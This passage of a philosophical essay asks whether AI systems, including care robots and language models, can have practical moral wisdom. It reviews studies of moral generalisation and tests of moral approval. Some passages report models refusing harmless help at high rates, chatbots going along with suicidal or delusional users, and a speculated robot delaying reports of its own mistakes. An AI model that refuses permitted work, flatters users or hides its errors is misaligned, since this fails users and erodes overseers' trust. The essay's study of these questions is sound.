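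Graff allows that a trained system could do as well as a good person, or better, but thinks that we couldn't reliably predict this in advance and so wouldn't let it make decisions that matter to us. Rule-based machines might still be suitable where we want decisions to be impersonal. Disaster triage is a plausible case, since most countries already use checklists or decision trees for it, but detecting benefit fraud is not. Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of such fraud. According to several politicians and journalists, this happened partly because officials relied on checklists and algorithms and had too little freedom to look at individual cases.

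### Ranking values and questioning goals

A robot that noticed everything relevant would still have to decide what to do when two values conflict. Groff and Symons imagine a system that has learned respect for persons from one set of examples and fairness from another. When a hospital is short of a treatment, applying the two principles may lead to different choices of patient. A third set of examples could teach the system which principle to apply, but they ask whether that lesson would need ranking too. A wise person can judge which value should come first in the particular case.

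Groff and Symons's most everyday example is someone who has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day, and who then gets a chance to fulfil a lifelong wish to hear the band Primus, a long journey away. At least some of us would forgive the broken promise. A teenager might insist that a promise is a promise, and Groff and Symons expect a machine to be no more flexible. They also discuss the painter Paul Gauguin, who left his wife and children to work in Tahiti. Some people excuse him because of his paintings, but hardly anyone would excuse an incompetent painter who did the same.

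The worry that ranking moral considerations requires an endless series of further rankings isn't very convincing. A single network can learn from thousands of cases in which respect and fairness conflict, and can adjust how much each one counts without a separate set of examples to govern the ranking. Groff and Symons also make the deeper argument that practical wisdom by definition doesn't consist in regular sequences of input and response, which are all a trained machine has to offer. But brain cells seem to behave in regular ways too, and we don't infer that people can't be wise. McDowell's claim was about rules stated in terms such as "promise" and "harm", so it doesn't cover the exact arithmetic inside a network, which is no more a moral code than the chemistry of a human brain is.

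Groff and Symons would reject this comparison. They hold that anyone who believes in practical wisdom must give up the common view that causation consists of regularities, and must accept that some things have powers that can't be reduced to regularities. They admit that their argument would do little to settle the matter for a Kantian or a utilitarian. A hospital that doesn't share their metaphysics has no strong reason to accept their limit on machines.

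Other critics, Sison and Redín (2021), argue in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)* that a machine can choose only the means to a goal that its algorithm sets. A chess program searches for a way to win but does not evaluate whether winning is worthwhile. They hold that the goal in ethics is to be a good agent, so it is inseparable from the agent and extends to everything the agent does.

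Someone might treat every moral question as a question about what would produce the most happiness. In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Sparks thinks this person isn't making moral judgements, even if their theory is correct, because "right" doesn't simply mean "produces the most happiness". To make a moral judgement, they must be able to ask whether following the theory is right, and the answer must affect what they do. Sparks calls this ability to step back from one's own motives "reflective distance".

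Most learning machines seem to be designed without the ability to question their goals. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximize a reward, and if that reward is fixed, the system never asks whether it should pursue it. Copying human verdicts doesn't help either. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed machines that try to satisfy human preferences while starting out unsure what those preferences are. Sparks finds this more promising but objects that whole societies have preferred to keep some people in subservient roles because of their race or gender. Even a machine that was certain what people wanted should be able to ask whether providing it would be right. Sparks sees no reason why such a machine would be impossible, but nobody yet knows what kind of uncertainty it would need.

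A robot that questions its instructions may alarm the hospital more than one that doesn't, but a robot can question an instruction without disobeying it. If the son tells the robot to leave the room, a sensible robot might go and then tell a nurse what it saw.

### What language models change

These arguments were easier to apply to systems that followed a list of rules, learned from labelled cases or pursued a fixed reward than they are to language models. Lazar once regarded technical work on machine ethics as mostly a waste of time and found it inconceivable that a machine could have morally informed perception. He now thinks that language models appear to have it.

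The argument about rules doesn't apply to language models, since nobody gives them a complete list of morally relevant features to check. Lazar even uses McDowell's premise to argue for moral competence in machines. AI agents that can operate many kinds of software will encounter far too many situations for any list of rules to cover, and developers' guidance will always be incomplete and open to interpretation. So the agents, or the systems that supervise them, will need enough moral competence to interpret that guidance.

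The argument about examples is harder to assess. A language model has no human body or childhood, but it has learned from text in which people explain, rebuke, forgive and ask each other how they would feel, so it may have picked up much of our form of life second-hand. Graff thought that engineers could only retrain a network with more examples, but a nurse can tell a language model what a gluten-free diet is for. If the model replies that it sees her point, that is weak evidence that it does, because its training text contains many such replies. The robot may also make the same mistake tomorrow unless it stores what she said.

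Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, tested how a language model generalizes from a narrow set of moral examples. They began with a small model trained only to be helpful, which gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of their test requests. They trained copies of it on 500 ordinary helpful replies and 500 suitable replies to harmful requests. The harmful requests all concerned harassment for some copies and illegal acts for others. Another model had revised the replies to fit one of four moral codes: consequentialism (judging actions by their results), duty, virtue, or obedience to human beings.

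The copies became much safer on subjects left out of their training. Even the least successful copy gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original model. The copies also tended to pick up the outlook behind the replies they were trained on. For example, models trained only on consequentialist replies about a single subject agreed more with consequentialist statements about ethics in general than with statements about duty. The code of obedience had a less clear effect.

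We wouldn't expect these results if models generalised as strangely as Wittgenstein's pupil. Del Pinal and colleagues suggest that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many kinds of character, and that further training brings one of them forward. But earlier researchers had found that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples could make it misbehave much more widely. The good effects were also uneven. The code of virtues produced the safest model when the training covered all the subjects, but the consequentialist code did when it covered only harassment.

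The experiment therefore weakens the argument about examples without refuting it. Refusing to help with a crime is an easy moral task on which all reasonable codes largely agree, and the case of the son with the form is much harder. Lazar suspects that a model's trained character may be coherent on subjects close to its training but not on those further away, though he hasn't yet tested this. He also points out that anyone who has described a real situation in under 500 words has already done almost all the work of noticing what matters morally. So the hospital can learn little from good scores on such descriptions about how well a robot would notice what matters among everything happening on a ward.

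Groff and Symons's prediction about rigid machines has some support. Lazar describes a study in which he and two colleagues asked language models to help people get around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules in cases where helping would do no harm. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved respect. xAI's Grok was equally undiscriminating, but it often helped, even with harmful requests. Claude and Google's Gemini drew the distinction noticeably better, though not perfectly. Such large differences between similar systems suggest that the rigidity comes from how companies train them, as Lazar believes, and not from a limit on what a machine can learn.

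The point about reflective distance holds up best. A language model can discuss at length whether following utilitarianism or any other theory is right. But Sparks also requires the answer to affect what the agent does, and a discussion can't show that it does.

### Knowing when to fetch a nurse

Engineers may make more progress with another part of wisdom, monitoring one's own reasoning. Johnson and colleagues think people need wisdom for problems that calculation can't solve, for example because the values at stake don't fit on one scale or because nobody can list the possible outcomes. People handle these problems with rules of thumb and stories they tell themselves about what might happen. The rules and stories often conflict, so a wise person also checks whether she has the information she needs, chooses between competing strategies, and watches for absurd results. One of their examples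 is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague because he knows more about the patient's history.

In 2024 and 2025, Johnson and colleagues judged AI systems to be especially weak at this, since they often invented an answer instead of admitting ignorance. Their proposals include training a system first to recognise when a situation calls for humility and then to act humbly. They also suggest building in checkpoints where a system must reconsider or ask for outside help if it isn't confident enough. They suspect that teaching machines to reason wisely may work better than aligning them with the right values, because people disagree about values and today's values may turn out to be mistaken.

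Self-monitoring doesn't guarantee good aims. Johnson and colleagues also give the example of Ron, a political consultant who imagines that his candidate has lost and works out what might have caused it. This is shrewd even if the candidate deserves to lose. They note that people who monitor their reasoning well tend to care more about the common good, and they hope that machines would too. But the link in people may depend on something machines lack, such as growing up among others who would suffer from their mistakes.

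Wisdom is also hard to measure. Johnson and colleagues say a test must describe each situation in rich detail and evaluate the reasoning as well as the result. Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas*, use a simpler method. They ask a person or a model to rank five responses to each of seven dilemmas, and score practical wisdom and four other virtues by comparing the rankings with fixed orderings. They kept an ordering only if at least 95% of its more than 100 evaluations confirmed it. A high score therefore shows agreement with what almost everyone already thinks. The test can't show how someone would judge a case people have no settled view on, or whether they would have noticed the dilemma without help.

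Karlan and Allen look for wisdom mainly in the people who design, sell and use a machine. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was crossing the road with her bicycle. The software never recognised her as a pedestrian, and the employee supervising the car had mostly been looking at her phone. Karlan and Allen argue that wise designers would have planned for the software's mistakes and for the boredom of a supervisor who had seen nothing go wrong for hours. They want engineers to build as much wise design as possible into the machine and to give its users a safe place to practise and find out how it fails.

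On this approach, the hospital doesn't need a wise robot if wise nurses are close by and the robot fetches them at the right time. But choosing the right time takes some wisdom too. If the robot calls a nurse about every visitor, the nurses will soon stop coming. If it calls only about problems on a list, it won't call one about the son with the form. The nurses can decide what to do about him, but not if no nurse is in the room and the robot doesn't notice the problem. The hospital should therefore ask the maker how the robot behaves in scenes like this one, where nobody has told it that something is wrong.

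## What experience of risk, time and personal stakes could add

A nurse who notices the son with the pen and the form has probably seen something like it before. Perhaps she once left such a room and heard a month later that the patient had signed away his house. The care robot has never regretted leaving a room, and it has had no childhood, no illness and no job to lose. If it runs on a language model, it relies mostly on what other people wrote. The hospital has to decide whether to count this history against the robot.

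Someone who thinks experience of risk, time and personal stakes matters to moral understanding could be making any of three claims. The weakest is that experience is how humans happen to acquire moral understanding. This is very plausible, but it leaves open whether a machine could acquire it differently. A stronger claim is that some of this understanding can be acquired only through experience. The strongest is that having lived through things is part of what understanding is, so a being with no past would lack it however well it judged. Most of the evidence supports the weakest claim, but people often use it to support the others.

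Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of artificial intelligence, anticipated this difficulty. In *Becoming Skilled in Doing What's Appropriate*, an interview by Shields, Dorn and colleagues (1996), he discussed his view that computers can't be intelligent because they have no bodies. He expected defenders of AI to reply that a child might need her body to learn to reason, but no longer need it once she could. They would accuse him of a genetic fallacy, which here means confusing how people came to have an ability with what the ability requires. They could say the same about the moral understanding a person gains from a bereavement or a bad mistake.

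### Risk and regret in becoming an expert

Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, gave a detailed account of why a learner has to risk something. They developed it with a grant from the US Air Force, which was arguing about how to train pilots for emergencies. The brothers knew nothing about pilots, so they thought about car drivers and changed the examples when they submitted their work.

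Stuart Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, describes the stages like this:

1. A novice follows rules about things that anyone can recognise without experience. A learner driver changes into second gear when the speedometer reaches ten.
2. An advanced beginner has learned from examples to recognise things that nobody can define exactly, such as the sound of a straining engine. She follows looser maxims about them.
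3. A competent driver can recognise so many things that they overwhelm her. She copes by choosing a plan, which tells her what to attend to and what to ignore. No rule tells her which plan to choose, so she feels responsible for the result.
4. A proficient driver comes into a wet bend and simply feels that she is going too fast. She still has to work out whether to brake or ease off.
5. An expert's foot lifts off the accelerator without her having to think about it.

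Emotion matters most in getting beyond competence, and someone who prefers the safety of rules will never get that far. Stuart Dreyfus thinks that elation strengthens the plans that worked and remorse inhibits those that failed, until the learner no longer needs rules to decide what is important. This requires her to feel her mistakes deeply, and even brood over them. She replays what she did step by step, more to absorb it than to analyse it.

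The Dreyfus brothers' evidence is uneven. In one experiment, the chess master Julio Kaplan had to add up numbers at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that experts rely very little on calculation, but it doesn't show that Kaplan had to suffer over his defeats to become an expert. Patricia Benner's research on nurses is more relevant. She found that trainees who stayed emotionally involved went on improving, while those who held back stagnated and eventually burned out trying to keep track of all the rules. *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (Rousse and Dreyfus, 2021) takes an example from Benner's work in which an expert nurse can tell from a patient's colour and eyes that his heart is about to fail, before the monitors show it.

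Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1991), in *Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise*, apply their model of skill acquisition to morality, assuming that acting well is a kind of expertise. They imagine a child who has learned never to lie. A killer asks where her friend is, she tells him, and the friend dies. She learns from her guilt that the rule needs an exception for cases where the truth would get someone seriously hurt. The revised rule also fails in some situations, and she regrets those failures too. With enough experience, she lies or tells the truth as the situation requires, without consulting a rule.

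A driver can tell from a skid that he has made a mistake. Hubert Dreyfus told his interviewers that ethics has no such test, and that regret has to take its place. A person who never felt regret could not learn ethics, just as someone who enjoyed skidding would never become a good driver. On this view, the care robot would be stuck with rules and maxims because it can't feel bad about anything.

Computer chess gives a reason to doubt that learning a skill requires emotional stakes. Stuart Dreyfus repeats a remark by the philosopher John Haugeland that chess machines are good at reaching their goal, but when it comes to winning, "they do not give a damn". In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that was given only the rules of chess, learned by playing against itself, and beat one of the strongest existing programs. AlphaZero searches ahead, but it relies on a neural network that evaluates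 a position at once, much as the Dreyfuses say a master does. During training, a numerical score for each game's result strengthened the judgements that had led to wins and weakened those that had led to losses, which is the role Stuart Dreyfus gives to elation and remorse.

Morality has no final score, however, so a language model's score comes largely from people who compare its answers, and they may be poor judges of expertise. Hubert Dreyfus describes viewers watching videos of beginners, competent practitioners and experts giving emergency resuscitation. Competent viewers mistook the competent performers for the experts, because those performers followed the same rules as they did. Only experts recognised the experts. He gives no figures, but if the story is right, merely competent raters will reward a model for competence rather than expertise. They will also reward advice before its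 results are known. A rater who approves of the advice "leave the family to sort it out" never hears what happened to the house. Training by feedback does give a model's answers consequences, but these usually depend only on a rater's brief approval.

A learner can also draw the wrong lesson from regret. The brothers require her to feel the regrets that her society considers appropriate. Huckleberry Finn felt them, and so he believed that helping Jim escape was wicked. People also sometimes regret good decisions because they turned out badly. Suppose a nurse respects a lucid man's wish for privacy and he dies in the night. She may feel terrible, but if she concludes that she should have phoned his sons, she will wrong the next patient who asks for privacy. In *Moral Luck* (1981), the philosopher Bernard Williams describes a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. We would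 think badly of the driver if he felt no worse than a bystander, but he would be mistaken to infer that he had driven carelessly.

So a learner needs a way to tell which regrets to learn from. Dreyfus and Dreyfus partly allow for this when they say that a wise person retraces how she came to see a situation as she does, looks for things she overlooked, and talks to people who see it differently. A robot might do all of that without remorse. Their account of how people become experts is convincing, and it gives the hospital a good reason to distrust a robot trained only on quick approval, but it doesn't show that a learner has to suffer.

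### Time and a life that ends

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observes that young people can become good at geometry, but that nobody thinks of them as having practical wisdom. Practical wisdom requires familiarity with particular situations, which takes a long time to gain, whereas a clever child can master mathematics because it is abstract. He adds that on subjects that depend on experience, the young say the right words without being convinced of them. He later says that people who have just begun a science can string its phrases together but don't yet know it, because it has to become part of them, and that takes time.

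Aristotle says the young can be good at mathematics but lack practical wisdom, and many people would say the same of a language model. His explanation is that the young have met too few particular situations, but a model has read about more of them than anyone could meet in a lifetime. It has read about them as finished stories, in no special order, and nothing it did affected how they turned out. Aristotle also says that a young man is unfit to study ethics because he lives by his passions, and that a mature man can have the same fault. If an artificial agent has no passions, it doesn't have that fault.

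Some writers think mortality matters to moral understanding. Yacobi (2025), in *The Ontological Barrier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that knowing we will die shapes our search for meaning and our morality, and that no improvement in programming could give a machine this awareness. Yacobi follows Martin Heidegger, who held that people live authentically only when they accept that they will die. Yacobi fears indifference from an intelligent machine more than malice. Yacobi offers little argument for the link between mortality and morality, but other philosophers have tried to establish it.

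Martha Nussbaum argues in *Mortal Immortals* (1989) that the Greek gods could not be brave, because a being that can't die can't risk its life. Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), argues that we value things partly because we don't have time for everything, and that ideas such as danger, illness and safety get much of their content from our knowledge that we can die. Williams wrote about Elina Makropulos, a character in a play who has taken an elixir and been 42 years old for three centuries. She has become cold and bored, and finally refuses to take any more of it. Williams thinks that anyone who lived forever would run out of reasons to go on.

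All three mainly address what could matter to a being in its own life. The robot needs to understand what matters in the life of the patient, who is the one who will die. An immortal could know what matters to him. It could also suffer loss, as Zeus does in the *Iliad* when he mourns his mortal son Sarpedon. The robot probably can't be brave, but it doesn't need to be for its job.

Scheffler's point about scarce time is harder to dismiss. People who have lain awake waiting for a test result know how long a night can feel. The robot can read a clock and know that patients dislike waiting, but if it computes nothing between requests, it has never waited for anything. It could have every relevant fact and still treat leaving a patient on a bedpan for forty minutes as a minor delay.

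Designers can give a machine something like a finite life. An agent trained by reinforcement learning tries to maximize the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are its rewards at successive steps and γ is usually a little less than one, so that later rewards count for less. If the run ends early, the remaining rewards never come, so an agent that could have expected good ones learns to avoid endings. It also learns to avoid irreversible steps when they close off better options. But the trainer then resets everything, perhaps millions of times, and a simulated patient who died is alive again. The agent learns that a death reduces its total reward, but it never has to carry on after one.

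A robot with a lasting memory would have to carry on with what it remembers. In *Reflexion* (2023), Noah Shinn and colleagues had language-model agents write down what went wrong after a failed attempt and read their notes before trying again. The agents improved at programming and other tasks without any change to the underlying models. David Silver and Richard Sutton go further in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), where they expect agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on measured results instead of a rater's opinion. A health assistant, for example, might learn from how well its user sleeps.

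Suppose the care robot has such a memory, and the lucid man whose secret it kept dies that night. The robot might write a note saying that a patient refused his tablet, asked for privacy and died at three in the morning. Such a note is like an advanced beginner's maxim, because it helps only if the robot recognises that the next case is similar. If the death also changed the numbers in the robot's network, that would be closer to what Stuart Dreyfus means by letting a mistake sink in. The robot might then notice different things without looking anything up.

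In both cases the robot lives with the results of its actions, at least in the sense that they change what it does next. But if the designers count every death as a failure, the robot will learn to phone the family regardless of what the patient wants. A nurse can grieve for the patient and still think she was right to keep quiet. The robot needs some way to judge that a choice was right despite a bad outcome, and a longer memory won't provide it.

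### Having something to lose

George Orwell once walked behind a prisoner on the way to the gallows in Burma and saw him step aside to avoid a puddle. Orwell wrote that until then he had never realised what it means to destroy a healthy, conscious man, and that he now saw "the unspeakable wrongness" of it.

Orwell already knew that the man was about to die. Sliwa uses the story to argue against the idea that moral understanding is skill in reasoning, because Orwell saw something rather than working it out. She compares this to looking at a patch of paint you have only been told is red, which also shows you the exact shade. Similarly, someone who visits a prison learns how it dehumanises people, in large and small ways, when before she may have known only that it does.

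Orwell was a bystander with nothing at stake, but Sliwa's other examples involve people's own experience. A disabled woman may understand prejudice against disabled people better than others do, and a woman who has worked in a hostile office may understand sexual harassment better. Neither has to be good at explaining it. They recognise it when it happens, notice small injustices that other people miss, and give them the right weight. Sliwa borrows an explanation from the philosopher David Lewis, who pointed out that people who have tasted Vegemite can afterwards remember, imagine and recognise the taste. She thinks experiencing injustice or poverty gives people the same abilities.

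One reply to the view that moral understanding requires personal experience is that people can learn from other people's experiences by reading about them. Orwell's "A Hanging", which describes a condemned man stepping around a puddle on his way to the gallows, has changed how many readers think about hanging. A language model has been trained on Orwell's essay too, along with accounts by prisoners, disabled people and victims of harassment, and no nurse has lived all those lives. A nurse who grew up poor has a kind of knowledge that the model lacks, but it may not help her much with a deaf patient.

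Sliwa thinks that even the most detailed description leaves something out. An art historian may recognise a particular blue and have no word for it. Before the word "stalking" became common in the early 1990s, a victim might have known how someone was wronging her but been unable to make others see it. A model trained on later writing has the word and thousands of accounts of stalking. It can also learn from Orwell's description of a condemned man stepping around a puddle on his way to be hanged, because Orwell was there and wrote it down. But it can't learn from the written record about a wrong that nobody has yet found words for, or one that seemed too small to write down.

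In *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, DeVita argues that people develop moral capacity by being involved with one another, and that studying a record of choices and their outcomes can't replace this involvement. He is responding to Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua Skorburg, who have proposed training a system on ethical rules and people's judgements about which facts matter in decisions such as who should get a kidney, after removing the effects of bias. As evidence, DeVita cites cases in which chatbots gave disastrous replies to people who were suicidal or delusional.

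Those failures look like those of a system that doesn't recognise danger. They could also come from training that rewards a chatbot for going along with its user, so they don't show that a lack of social experience was to blame. DeVita uses "moral knowledge" to mean moral experiences and "the dispositions they construct". If the robot needs the dispositions, we can ask whether anything other than moral experiences could construct them.

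The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio would try to give the machine some experience of its own. Their paper *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019) starts from homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps conditions such as its temperature within the limits it needs to survive. They think an animal knows from its feelings how well this is going. A machine that had to keep itself within such limits might acquire something similar, and with it a reason to care about what it does. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes how they would build one from soft materials full of sensors, so that a cut in its skin would be a real threat to it, and one it could detect and respond to by repairing the cut. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) makes a related case for robots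 that look after old people, arguing that agents that never have to face the conditions of having a body may not understand how or why to care for anyone.

A machine that cares about itself needn't care about a patient. Man and Damasio accept this and would also give their robot empathy by unbreakably linking its own feelings to other people's. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, tested a very simple version in a simulation of two agents, each with an energy level that was either high or low. At each step, a high level had a one in ten chance of dropping, and it stayed low until the agent got food. Only one agent, the possessor, could reach the food, and at each step it either ate or passed food to its partner. The run ended if either agent went too long without food.

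The possessor learned by reinforcement. Its reward depended on how far it reduced its "drive", a measure of how badly it needed energy. In two of the four versions, Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's drive to the possessor's own.

| Could the possessor see its partner's energy level? | Did the partner's need add to its own drive? | What the possessor learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | It rarely shared, and the runs stayed short |
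| Yes | No | It rarely shared, and the runs stayed short |
| No | Yes | It shared often, whether or not its partner was hungry |
| Yes | Yes | It shared mainly when its partner was hungry |

They found similar results in two larger simulations, in which agents had to fetch food and carry it to each other. In one, an agent brought food back to another that had run out of energy and could no longer move.

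Having something to lose did not by itself lead the agent to help its partner, and neither did seeing that the partner was hungry. An agent that saw the hunger and ignored it resembles Dishaw's hedge fund manager, who knows what his price rise will do to patients but doesn't count it as a reason. The success of the other two versions is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had written the partner's welfare into the reward. They also didn't test a possessor with no needs of its own that was rewarded only for keeping its partner fed, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent must be vulnerable itself before it can look after someone else.

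Yoshida and Man's work does show that somebody has to decide how much weight to give the other party's interests. They chose one half. For a care robot, that weight would matter more than whether its skin could tear, and making the robot vulnerable might only give it an interest that competes with the patient's. A nurse who fears for her job may be slow to report that she gave the wrong dose, and a robot with something to lose would have the same temptation to delay reporting its mistakes.

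### A wise nurse with no past

The arguments so far concern whether a machine could acquire moral understanding without the experiences people have. The strongest claim is that this is impossible by definition, because those experiences are part of the understanding. An imaginary case tests that claim.

Ruth is the wisest nurse in the hospital and has worked there for thirty years. One night a freak accident produces a cell-for-cell copy of her, who turns up for the morning shift. The copy seems to remember the first patient Ruth lost, and the one who signed away his house, though she has never met either. When a patient's son holds out his pen, she stays in the room, asks the patient whether he would like tea, and sends for a colleague who knows the family.

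If Ruth would have understood what was wrong in that room, it is very hard to believe that her copy doesn't. The copy has all six abilities that Hills lists. She counts the patient's tiredness as a reason to put off the signing, as Dishaw requires. The case is more complicated on Sliwa's view, because the copy's belief that sons sometimes bully their fathers rests partly on memories of things she never saw. If the accident was pure chance, she is right by luck, like the pupil who happened to get the accurate textbook. But if a machine had copied Ruth by design, the memories would carry information about real events, much as testimony does. So even Sliwa's view requires a reliable connection to the facts, which the copy can have without having been there.

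Donald Davidson would disagree. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987) he imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing a creature physically identical to himself. He thought the creature could not have thoughts or mean anything by its words, because it had never learned the words through contact with the world. If he is right, Ruth's copy understands nothing about the patient, but she doesn't understand what a tablet is either, so the argument isn't specific to morality. It is also weaker against a language model than against the copy, because the model has a past in which training connected it, indirectly, with the people who wrote the text.

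Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, argues that an artificial system needs three things to have a character: something at stake for itself, enough continuity for its emotional episodes to add up to a history, and a model of itself that ties this history to lasting values. Without them, Zare thinks, an emotion may occur in a system but doesn't belong to an agent. Yet Zare also defines character as a stable organisation of emotional dispositions, and Ruth's copy has that on her first morning. She also has the required continuity, if that means being able to build up a history from then on, whereas a robot that forgets everything at the end of each shift doesn't. Zare adds that a system could meet all three conditions and still have indefensible aims, so a history wouldn't guarantee goodness.

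The copy does lack some things. If Ruth lost her father last year, she can tell a grieving daughter so, and that may comfort the daughter. The copy couldn't honestly say the same once she knew what she was. She has kept no promises and has nobody to apologise to. Some patients may want to be looked after by someone who has been through the same thing, and the hospital should respect that. But they would be asking for company or honesty, and the copy can still understand their situation as well as Ruth does.

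The strongest claim is therefore hard to accept, but rejecting it gives only limited support to the view that the robot understands morality. The copy by definition has every disposition that Ruth acquired over thirty years, and nobody has shown that a robot has them. Reading, feedback and a long memory may be able to produce them all. If they can't, some understanding depends on experience, at least for any machine that people know how to build.

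### How a lack of experience would show

If the robot lacks something that Ruth has, written cases are a poor way to find it because, as Lazar points out, the writer has already picked out most of the morally relevant details. Orwell could presumably have written a good essay against hanging before he saw the prisoner step around a puddle. Sliwa's disabled woman and harassed office worker might do no better on written cases than anyone else, because their advantage lies in what they notice and how much weight they give it.

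On the ward, the robot might handle a situation badly even if it would probably give the right answer when asked about it afterwards. It might not register that a talkative patient has said nothing since his son arrived. It might mention the patient's embarrassment in its report but give it almost no weight against finishing the round on time. It might deal well with bullying, which has a name and a large literature, and badly with a way of mistreating patients that nobody has described yet. After a death, it might carry on exactly as before, or start phoning every family.

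None of these faults would prove that a lack of experience caused it. The robot's camera might have been pointing at the tablets, or its training might have taught it that people like a punctual robot. Experienced nurses have such faults too. Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote John Dewey's warning that an expert gets set in his ways, and a nurse who has seen a thousand frightened patients may have stopped noticing their fear. The hospital should therefore compare the robot with the nurses who would otherwise do the job, on an ordinary afternoon and without anyone telling it what to look for. If it does as well as they do, the hospital has no reason to reject it for lacking experience. It shouldn't be alone with a patient if it does worse, whatever the cause.

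## How to design a test that imitation would fail

A trial on a real ward takes months, and the robot's mistakes can harm patients, so the hospital will want to try the robot on written cases first. The maker will probably bring its own evidence that people agree with the robot's answers or like them, since that is the easiest kind to collect.

### Agreeing with a crowd

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) described Delphi, a system that predicts people's moral judgements. Jiang and colleagues took a language model that could already answer common-sense questions and trained it on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. The judgements came from crowd workers, who do short online tasks for small payments. Delphi produced a brief verdict on any phrase a user typed in. For example, it classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as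 okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On examples kept out of its training, Delphi gave the correct verdict 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, then one of the best general language models.

"Correct" here meant that Delphi's verdict matched the crowd's, whether or not the crowd was right. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) argues that averaging people's opinions is a poor substitute for ethics, because ethics changes as people argue and dissent. A Delphi trained on doctors' opinions in 1960 would probably have approved of hiding a cancer diagnosis from the patient, as most doctors then did, and it would have scored very well by this measure.

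The people whose judgments trained Delphi were also far from representative. Much of the material came from Reddit, and where researchers had recorded who labelled it, most of the labellers were white and lived in the United States. Some of Delphi's verdicts weren't moral ones. One was that drinking soy milk is bad if you are allergic to soy, which is health advice.

The bear examples are better evidence than the 92.8% figure, because a few extra words changed Delphi's verdict in the right direction each time. But Jiang and colleagues chose those examples as illustrations, and they admit that Delphi was biased and inconsistent.

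### Preferring the machine's advice

Other researchers have measured approval directly. Colin Allen and colleagues proposed a comparative moral Turing test, in which judges compare a machine's moral answers with a person's, and the machine passes if they find its answers at least as good. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues ran a version of this test in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024). They asked 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course why each of ten acts was or wasn't wrong, and kept the best answer for each act. GPT-4 answered the same questions. Then 286 American adults compared the ten pairs of answers without knowing that a computer had written half of them.

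The participants judged GPT-4's answers to be more intelligent, trustworthy, fair and virtuous than the students', though not more compassionate. For a typical quality, the median participant chose GPT-4's answer in only one or two more pairs than the student's. After the researchers revealed that one answer in each pair came from a computer, 80% of the participants identified it correctly more than half the time.

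The ten acts included robbing a man at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. For the robbery, the student wrote that the robber took a hard-working person's money to feed his addiction, and GPT-4 wrote about the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy. Almost everyone can already see that the robbery is wrong, and both reasons were good, so the participants were mostly comparing prose. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to the study, attributes the preference for GPT-4's answers to style, and Aharoni and colleagues accept that style and content are hard to separate.

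Harder questions gave a similar result. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) first had 501 American adults rate moral explanations from GPT-3.5 and from other people. The adults rated GPT-3.5's slightly higher. The researchers then had 900 people rate advice from a newer model, GPT-4o, and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, his *New York Times* column. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the raters found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. GPT-4o also used more moral and positive words, which may explain part of its lead.

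Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that GPT-4o may have read some of the columns during its training. They avoided this problem by testing GPT-4 on 20 dilemmas that appeared after its release. Participants still preferred GPT-4's advice to Appiah's in 57% of blind comparisons. A small panel of clergy and academics with expertise in ethics preferred it in 55.5%, which could easily be chance. So the model's popularity doesn't depend on it having memorised the column.

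A high rating for a machine's moral advice doesn't show that the machine understood anything. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that someone reading quickly might have trouble accepting an answer that the columnist, Appiah, had thought about for a long time. Ratings also depend on things other than the advice. In a second experiment by Meincke and colleagues, Appiah's advice was preferred 53.2% of the time by people who knew who had written each answer, and 46.3% of the time by people who didn't. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) found that people agreed less with a judgement if they believed a machine had made it, whether or not one had.

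Human feedback has already trained language models to win approval, so a test that asks people which answer they like measures what the models were trained to do. People are also quick to see a mind behind fluent writing. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this "linguistic pareidolia", after our habit of seeing faces in clouds.

### What a better test has to overcome

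Haas and colleagues name three challenges in testing moral competence. One, the facsimile problem, makes familiar questions nearly useless. The UAB Reporter explains that language models have in effect memorised the internet, including the moral questions that experts wrote for testing people and the commentary on the answers. Testers therefore need questions that the models haven't seen and can't answer just by guessing what we want to hear.

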